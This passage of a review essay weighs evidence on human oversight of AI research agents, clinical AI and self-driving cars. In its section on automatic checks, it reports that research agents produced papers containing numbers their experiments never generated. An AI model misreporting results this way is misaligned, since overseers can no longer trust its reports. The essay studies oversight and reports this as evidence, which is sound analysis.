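*Agon* (2026), which describes a competing system, points out that no real person took part. Liu and colleagues wrote the interventions in advance and inserted them at fixed stages. The result therefore can't show that people get tired or careless when they have to approve everything. It probably also exaggerates what an ordinary supervisor would add, since scripted interventions are always timely and useful. The scores are also less independent than they look. In the cross-validation example, they came from the system's own final quality check.

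A separate test on 25 topics graded only the experiments, not the finished papers. The overall score rose from 0.596 without guidance to 0.648 with it, a much smaller gain. The scores for writing and running code barely changed, while the score for analysing results rose from 0.442 to 0.523. If this is right, people should spend their time interpreting the results and leave most of the programming to the agents.

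### Three papers at a workshop

In *Agent Laboratory* and *AutoResearchClaw*, the developers arranged the grading themselves. For the AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with academic partners, the reviewers did not know which papers were AI-written. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. A workshop is a smaller side event with a lower bar for acceptance.

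One paper reported a negative result about a method for helping neural networks generalise. It received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The other two, which *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) lists as studies of mislabelled data and of pest detection, did not pass.

People chose the workshop and therefore the broad theme. They also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking whether the idea suited the workshop and whether the code did what the paper claimed. They did not edit anything. Lu and colleagues argue that without this selection the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but a system that submitted everything it wrote would probably have had fewer than one in three papers accepted.

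One acceptance is also a low bar, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³), or 73% if each had only half the usual chance. Lu and colleagues' own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, and experts including Jeff Clune, a senior author on Lu and colleagues' paper, called the accepted paper mediocre, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

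Another system, Zochi, reportedly did better, with a paper in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing. But its developer, Intology, had people help prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers, so people did much of the final judging.

### The original authors as reviewers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary peer review is too unreliable to settle that question. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

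Kirgis and colleagues therefore took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave them to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how language models take on personas and how to control them. The other was how to design a way to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it expects. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments, and it did all the research and writing itself. The original authors then graded its papers.

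The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed with the literature reviews, though, and thought the initial ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. When asked beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

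The agents failed because of decisions they made after a promising start. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the study of unusual data, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, though it had 110 hours left to look for a better approach. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

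The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the problems the human experts later raised. But the reviewers mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A human supervisor might have helped by pointing out which objection mattered most.

The experiment had no guided version, so this is only a guess about the effect of guidance. People did step in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but they gave no advice on the research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. The experiment covered only two questions. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of them with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's agent software. The new agent used a real dataset instead of artificial ones, but otherwise made many of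 the same mistakes and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team's conclusion that these agents lacked judgement is still persuasive, because the logs show that the agents gave up on ideas with most of their time and money unspent.

### When an AI grades the papers

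Many claims about autonomous research rely on AI reviewers, which tend to overrate AI-written papers. In Schmidgall and colleagues' study, AI reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave them 3.8. The reviewing software was adapted from the AI Scientist project, whose current version predicts conference decisions on human-written papers about as well as human reviewers do. A reviewer that works well on human-written papers can evidently still overrate AI-written ones, perhaps because they look polished even when the research is poor.

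*Agon* cites another study in which AI reviewers gave three AI-written manuscripts an average score of 7.73 and human experts gave them 6.01. The two groups agreed closely on code quality and disagreed most on scientific rigour and writing.

This makes it hard to interpret results such as those in *PaperClaw* (2026), where an AI judge gave the same overall score of 7.0 to one autonomous paper and one human-guided paper on different topics. The judge gave another autonomous draft only 3.0 because the run had stalled and produced no measurements, so a person may be most useful for rescuing a stalled project.

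Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for autonomy in *ScientistTwo*. People give their system a research problem, and it does the rest, including a simulated peer review. Nam and colleagues report on the project page that the system beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 problems, and that two AI reviewers rated its papers higher than the average accepted conference paper. One of those reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was the most lenient of the tools that Kirgis and colleagues' agents used. It recommended accepting early drafts of work that the human experts later rejected.

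The 86 wins are better evidence than the ratings because Nam and colleagues reran the code to confirm the reported numbers. But the problems came from published papers, so the system already had a measure of success and a score to beat, and it did not have to determine whether the questions were worth asking.

Agents showed similar strengths and weaknesses in the largest trial of this kind. Between August and November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers on the platform alphaXiv, while people set the general directions and budgets. Two AI judges compared 202 of the papers with recent human ones, without knowing which were which. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), the agents' papers scored 9.02 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human papers, but the human papers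 scored slightly higher for novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04).

The high mark for rigour is doubtful. Running the code to test serious criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, according to Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*. Reading a paper is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning its experiments, for AI reviewers and probably for people too. These cases had already drawn objections and were not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that half of all the papers were wrong.

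### Mathematicians and laboratory scientists

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google workbench designed for mathematicians to direct AI agents throughout a project. The agents search the literature, run calculations and try to prove theorems. In early tests, the workbench helped researchers solve open problems and find papers they had overlooked. The mathematicians decided what to work on and could change direction during the project.

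The system also scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. This was a record at the time, but the benchmark tests problems that someone else has already defined. We can't tell from the score how much the mathematicians contributed to the open problems, or whether the agents could have solved those alone. We also can't tell from a few successes in early tests how often the workbench wasted a mathematician's time.

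In biology, people have to do more because they must carry out the experiments. Google's AI co-scientist has agents debate and refine hypotheses, but Liu and colleagues note that it does not run experiments. Schmidgall and colleagues describe an earlier project in which a team of agents, with high-level feedback from a researcher, designed new nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

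A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has automated more of the process. Its system searched about 60,000 known facts about yeast for patterns and combined them with measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. Robots tested some of the hypotheses, and the results showed, for instance, that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid.

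People set the limits of the research and did some of the physical work. They also chose hypotheses about five of the 16 amino acids the system had covered. This makes it hard to credit the findings to the AI alone, because a biologist would naturally choose the ideas that seemed most likely to work. The laboratory could have separated the human and AI contributions by also testing a random sample of the hypotheses that people passed over.

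### AI companies that automate their own research

AI companies have the best access to new models and a strong interest in showing that those models can do research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had beaten ideas from 28 human researchers on seven failures that it used as test cases. The result is self-reported, and Anthropic does not treat it as a direct comparison between people and AI. It also doesn't show whether human guidance would have improved the automated researchers' work, because it compares that work with human researchers' ideas.

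OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The figure is the company's own, but it is useful because it is less flattering than most. It covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks where a person stepped in and the agent failed anyway. It also doesn't distinguish between rescuing a failing experiment and restarting a program.

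Such claims are hard for outsiders to check. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical report on the release, doesn't mention this.

Independent projects have found that agents can outperform people on AI research with a clear target. Kirgis and colleagues list one in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. This result is compatible with their own finding because the agents in that project could measure every attempt, whereas those in the two NeurIPS studies had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

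### Where an automatic check can replace a person

Automatic checks make it practical to let agents work alone. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that in mathematics and program search, a computer can often test a candidate solution as soon as an AI produces it, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AI systems in mathematics and program search have improved on results that had stood for decades by generating huge numbers of candidates and keeping the best.

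The value of guidance depends on how much it costs to check results. In an invented example, an unattended agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in 100 attempts. With a researcher's advice, it succeeds once in 20. In one field a computer checks each result for free, and in another an expert must spend four hours on each at $100 an hour.

| | Automatic check | Expert check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt and its check | $10 | $410 |
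| Average cost of a success without guidance | $1,000 | $41,000 |
| Average cost of a success with guidance, before paying for the advice | $200 | $8,200 |
| Most that guidance can be worth per attempt | $40 | $1,640 |

At the same hourly rate, the researcher can spend up to 24 minutes guiding each attempt in the first field and more than 16 hours in the second. So it usually makes sense to let the agent fail many times when checking is cheap, but avoiding bad attempts is worth a lot of human time when checking is expensive, even if the guidance is equally effective in both fields.

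The case for letting AI work unattended is clearest for formal proofs and for making code faster. A proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones, and timing a program shows whether it got faster. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove and that the faster program still works correctly.

Automatic checks also help in less tidy research, but they cover only part of it. When Liu and colleagues switched off the software that compares a paper's numbers with the logged results, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained numbers that the experiments had never produced. The check was therefore essential, although it had also let through the cross-validation paper full of zeros.

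For open-ended questions, people should therefore keep the decisions about what to study, which evidence would settle it and what the results mean. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) similarly concludes that collaboration under human control is the most reliable arrangement. Part of its evidence is a randomised study in which AI feedback improved people's peer reviews in 89% of cases, but that study doesn't show that people improve AI's work. Better support comes from the failures of unattended agents and from cases where people knew something that could not be learned from the data, as the teams in the AgentDS contest did about hospital patients. A person can easily add such knowledge at the design stage, whereas an expert who sees only the finished paper may have to make the agent start again.

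## What has medicine found when AI works with and without a clinician?

In tests on written cases, AI alone has generally scored at least as high as doctors who use it. Better workflows have narrowed the gap, but doctors using AI still haven't clearly beaten AI alone. With real patients, researchers have mostly tested AI on narrower tasks. AI has cut the number of radiologists needed per mammogram without a measurable loss of safety, and an automated eye test has let a clinic complete more visits per specialist hour.

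In a written case, the doctor or the AI gets a summary of the relevant facts, and graders score the answer. A high score therefore doesn't show that a patient would have done better. Of the studies below, only a trial of breast screening and one in primary care report what happened to patients' health.

### Doctors who scored lower than the AI they were using

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders did not know which group an answer came from.

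Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The true effect of using GPT-4 on their scores could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The AI-only score has a weaker basis than the other two because it comes from three runs on the six cases. The researchers had also refined the AI's prompt beforehand, while the doctors wrote their own. People had already collected and summarised the facts, which is a large part of diagnosing a real patient. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

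The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or rejected correct suggestions. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

In a follow-up trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors described how they would manage five patients presented in writing. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Doctors with GPT-4 still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in summarizing these trials.

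### Changing who goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the six diagnostic cases and the scoring from the 2023 trial but changed how the doctors worked. They gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on any disagreements. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then consulted the AI and could revise its answers.

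| Same six cases | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (average) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |

The AI-only score is 90% in the paper's abstract and 87% in its results. With either figure, the difference between the AI and the doctors who used it was not statistically significant. So changing the workflow probably helped doctors gain most of the AI's advantage, though the doctors and the version of GPT-4 had also changed since 2023.

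The 75% for doctors without AI comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI second. Some of that group's 7-point gain could therefore have come from thinking about the case again.

The second opinion was also less independent than intended. Doctors pasted in their own answers, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. Its output still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

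### Newer models and better arguments

Doctors have gained more from AI in some recent tests. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 written cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. All the doctors saw the same cases twice, and no group tried again without AI, so the AI may not account for all of the improvement.

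*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that AI help raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% among 46 doctors. Supporting citations made the doctors more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was correct or wrong. Doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a citation, up from 34% without one. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, down from 92%.

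On these figures, a supporting citation improves a doctor's final answers only if the AI is right in more than about 57% of the cases where the two disagree and one of them is right. The true threshold may differ, because answers with good citations may also have been more convincing for other reasons.

### An approval gate tested with actors

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested guardrailed AMIE, an approval-gated system built by Google. It interviews a patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. Afterwards it writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can edit both, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

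The patients were actors following 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians reviewed their work too. The reviewers did not know who or what had done each interview.

Independent doctors rated the overall result favourably in 68% of the cases handled by the AI, 43% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 35% of those handled by early-career physicians. The human groups had no training in this unusual way of working, so the gap probably exaggerates the AI's advantage over ordinary care, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that they likely underestimated the clinicians.

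Reviewing the AI's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. But the consultation times come from an earlier study, and a real clinic would also need time for the follow-ups that reviewers requested.

The study is also one of the few to show what approval adds, because the independent doctors rated the AI's drafts before and after the physician's edits. The edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Edits to the human groups' drafts improved the diagnosis more often, in 17% to 20% of scenarios. A reviewer seems less likely to improve a draft that is already good, and more likely to make it worse.

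But diagnosis ratings don't cover everything a reviewer does. Physicians often added tests or directed the patient to more urgent care, and they could correct details the AI got wrong. In one case, the AI's notes left out pain in the upper right abdomen and so described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Sixty scenarios are too few to show how often physician approval would stop a rare, dangerous mistake of this kind.

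The reviewers and raters may also have wanted different things from the notes. Many edits only shortened the text, for example by removing the AI's explanation of its diagnosis, which a rater might have found useful.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated why experts may not improve when given good AI advice. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, with and without the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists, not by what later happened to the patients.

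The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their estimates did move about 18% closer to the AI's. This helped them when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and hurt them when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

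The study's statistical model suggests that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves.

An invented example shows the second mistake. A patient has a 20% chance of a lung problem, or odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. The AI then flags the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, but a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, and now believes the chance is 69%.

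Underweighting alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it, but double counting can leave them worse off. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice.

The algorithm dates from 2019, and radiologists might add less to a newer one that also used the clinical history. The conclusion was also calculated from past cases, and nobody in the experiment treated patients under the proposed division of work.

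### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of work on real patients. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

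Every woman's scan still had at least one human reader, and the AI selected the scans most likely to show cancer for a second. Screen-reading work fell by 44% and the number of cancers found rose by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Giving every scan one reader instead of two would have cut the work by 50%, so a 44% cut implies that about 88% of scans had one reader and 12% had two.

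This arrangement is risky if the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer. Only one person then reads the scan instead of two, and the low score may make that reader less careful. The trial's main outcome would pick up such errors because it counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's screening has found nothing and before her next screening is due, or within two years of the screening if it was her last.

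*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
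| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%. The top of the range is just below that limit, so the AI arrangement passed as "non-inferior". The 12% reduction in later diagnoses described in some coverage, such as a report by ecancer, is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

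The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but some of it may come from detecting slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Those extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. However, fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive or large.

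MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a service can safely reduce human checking, because it followed real patients for long enough to count missed cancers. It did not measure deaths, and it had no group in which the AI cleared women by itself. Its results also can't show how much of the benefit came from using AI to choose how many readers see each scan and how much came from the AI's marks on the images.

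### Eye tests that send patients home

AI clears patients by itself in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which reads photographs of the retina without a clinician's review. In its main trial, which included 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The manufacturer accepts liability for the result and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system.

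Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested how such a system affects a clinic's throughput. At a busy eye service in Bangladesh, they randomly chose on which of 105 clinic days the AI's result would be used. On days when it was used, patients the system cleared could go home without seeing a specialist, and everyone else saw one as usual.

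The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on AI days, compared with 1.14 on other days, a gain of 40%. Across all patients, the gain was about 21%.

The specialists personally saw about 1.12 diabetes patients per hour in both groups, so the whole gain came from 331 visits that the AI completed alone. The clinic had far more patients waiting than it could see, so others immediately took the free places. A clinic with short queues would save specialists' time but might not complete more visits.

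In this population the AI detected 93.9% of cases, as judged by human graders, and correctly cleared 84.0% of people without the disease. A rough calculation from these rates suggests that about five of the 331 patients it sent home had the disease. The trial did not follow patients to see whether anyone lost sight as a result. It involved only three specialists, and some of its authors had ties to the system's maker.

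In this design, the AI can end a visit only by finding no disease, and a false alarm leads to nothing worse than a specialist appointment. But a clinic that sends cleared patients home loses a routine way to discover the cases it missed. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes the related point that such systems increase throughput and access but lose continual feedback from clinicians.

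Without an automated test, patients may also go untested. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered the autonomous test completed screening (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). An imperfect test can find more disease than a better one if more people take it.

Some doctors expect autonomous AI to spread well beyond screening. In August 2026, Emanuel and co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that, on five kinds of thinking task, AI alone may soon outperform doctors who use AI, and that some services could run autonomously by 2030. This is a forecast rather than a trial result. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes in its summary of the article that payment and liability rules are still based on the assumption that a clinician is involved.

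### Better decisions, but not measurably better health

A randomised trial with real patients, published in June 2026, gave frontline primary care clinicians a generative AI tool to support their decisions. Their decisions improved, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

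A real gain in decision quality can leave short-term results unchanged, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does and the benefits of a better decision may take years to appear. Still, the trial is a reason for caution about the written-case studies, which measured no benefit beyond higher scores. The trial compared clinicians with and without AI and did not test AI alone.

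Another trial with real patients did vary the amount of human help. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared patients who used a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, patients who used it with human assistance, and patients who did not use it. The specialists' notes on diagnosis, tests and treatment did not differ detectably between the groups. This suggests the specialists did not simply copy the chatbot's assessment, but it doesn't show which patients got the right diagnosis.

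## What does driving show about a human as backup?

A person is an unreliable backup for a car that drives itself nearly all the time, because they rarely have to take over and have only seconds to respond when they do. Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, while systems that drive under a person's supervision have not clearly reduced crashes. But this doesn't prove that removing the person makes a car safer, because the two kinds of car differ in much more than supervision.

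### Who is driving?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, explains the standard levels of driving automation in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment, which is a form of exception supervision. Level 3 cars, which are very rare, drive themselves until they signal the person in the driver's seat to take over. At Level 4, the car does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions.

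Driverless fleets still employ people who monitor the cars remotely. At most companies, these workers advise the driving software but don't drive, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. They can help the software find a way past roadworks, but they can't brake for a child who runs into the street. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the cars themselves.

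Waymo's crash statistics cover "rider-only" miles, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues define as miles driven with no human driver in the car or operating it remotely. This is close to fully autonomous, although staff may still give advice.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

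| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

The ranges are approximate calculations from the published figures. They allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

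The first row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo uses police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If it had missed three serious-injury crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%.

Intersections account for much of the improvement. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with an expected 404. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93% and those involving cyclists by 86%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

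The most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examined crash reports from all driverless operators and found a mix of crash types that fits this pattern. But a small share of intersection crashes doesn't show that a company has few crashes overall.

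The reported reduction in injury crashes depends strongly on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate is higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), but its reported reduction is also larger there (90%, compared with 71%) because the estimated human rate is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

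IIHS checked Waymo's record independently. The researchers removed duplicates from the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government. Because these included even minor scrapes, the researchers also judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation switched on, 22% met that standard. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%.

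The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, however, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, and Waymo's weighting of the benchmark towards riskier neighbourhoods may also contribute to the gap.

Some of the human drivers in these benchmarks were drunk or tired, and many had old cars. Waymo says the mileage data needed for a comparison with sober drivers or taxi drivers don't exist. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did make a comparison with newer cars, using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars and 92% fewer than all cars. So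 the age of the cars explains very little of the gap.

But Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other driverless cars are. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, another operator, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage. Software faults can also affect a whole fleet at once. In 2025 Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars because they could drive into chains and gates, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

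### Partial automation adds little to emergency braking

Cars with partial automation usually have automatic emergency braking too, so a fair test compares them with cars that have only the braking and similar safety features. Cicchino (2024) made this comparison in *Convenience or safety system?*, using police records from 17 US states on the kinds of crash that partial automation should be able to prevent.

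At first sight, Nissan's partial automation seemed to help. Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without crash-avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and 62% for those with partial automation.

But the extra benefit was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. The difference between cars with and without the system was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have headlights rated "acceptable" instead of "poor" (IIHS, 2024). Better headlights, or differences between the drivers, may therefore explain the apparent benefit. BMW's system made no significant difference to crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane.

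Insurance claims gave a similar result. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Rogues with emergency braking and forward collision warning, and partial automation did not reduce them further.

These studies could have missed a real benefit. The records show whether a car had the system but not whether it was on, which makes any effect look smaller. Alibaba's assistant similarly had little effect on workers who seldom used it. The cars were five to 11 years old by 2024. Still, an earlier comparison cited by Cicchino also found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without the Super Cruise system.

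Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles, with the person driving and the machine stepping in when a crash is close. Studies that Cicchino cites found that it cuts the risk of rear-end crashes by up to half. A machine is much better suited than a person to waiting for a rare emergency, because a sensor checks the road just as often after a thousand quiet hours as in the first.

### The takeover problem

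If a car averages 30 mph and needs help once every 10,000 miles, its driver will watch it drive without a problem for about 333 hours, or eight full working weeks, and then have to react within seconds.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that followed 20 drivers for a month and found that they grew less attentive as they became familiar with the technology. In a survey reported in CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*, regular users of systems including Tesla's Autopilot said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

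Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with cameras, warnings and sensors in the steering wheel. In 2024, IIHS rated these safeguards "poor" in 11 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal. IIHS assessed the design of the safeguards, so the rating doesn't show how inattentive Tesla drivers are.

Drivers supervising an automated car can watch the road and still crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments at Volvo with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of nearly faultless automated driving, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

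With 76 drivers, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%. People may also take less care on a test track, where they expect the experimenters to keep them safe. But distraction doesn't easily explain the result, because the drivers saw the object and apparently expected the car to deal with it. Only drivers who highly trusted the automation crashed. The researchers concluded that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to take an active part.

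People who do react have less time left than if they had been driving. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people began to steer or brake later with partial automation than without it and came closer to a collision. At 45 mph, a car travels about 20 metres for each second of delay. An early alert helps. In a test-track experiment, the car alerted 17 drivers to take over before roadworks came into view, and none of them crashed. In the Volvo experiments, by contrast, the obstacle was the first sign of trouble.

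### Five seconds in Tempe

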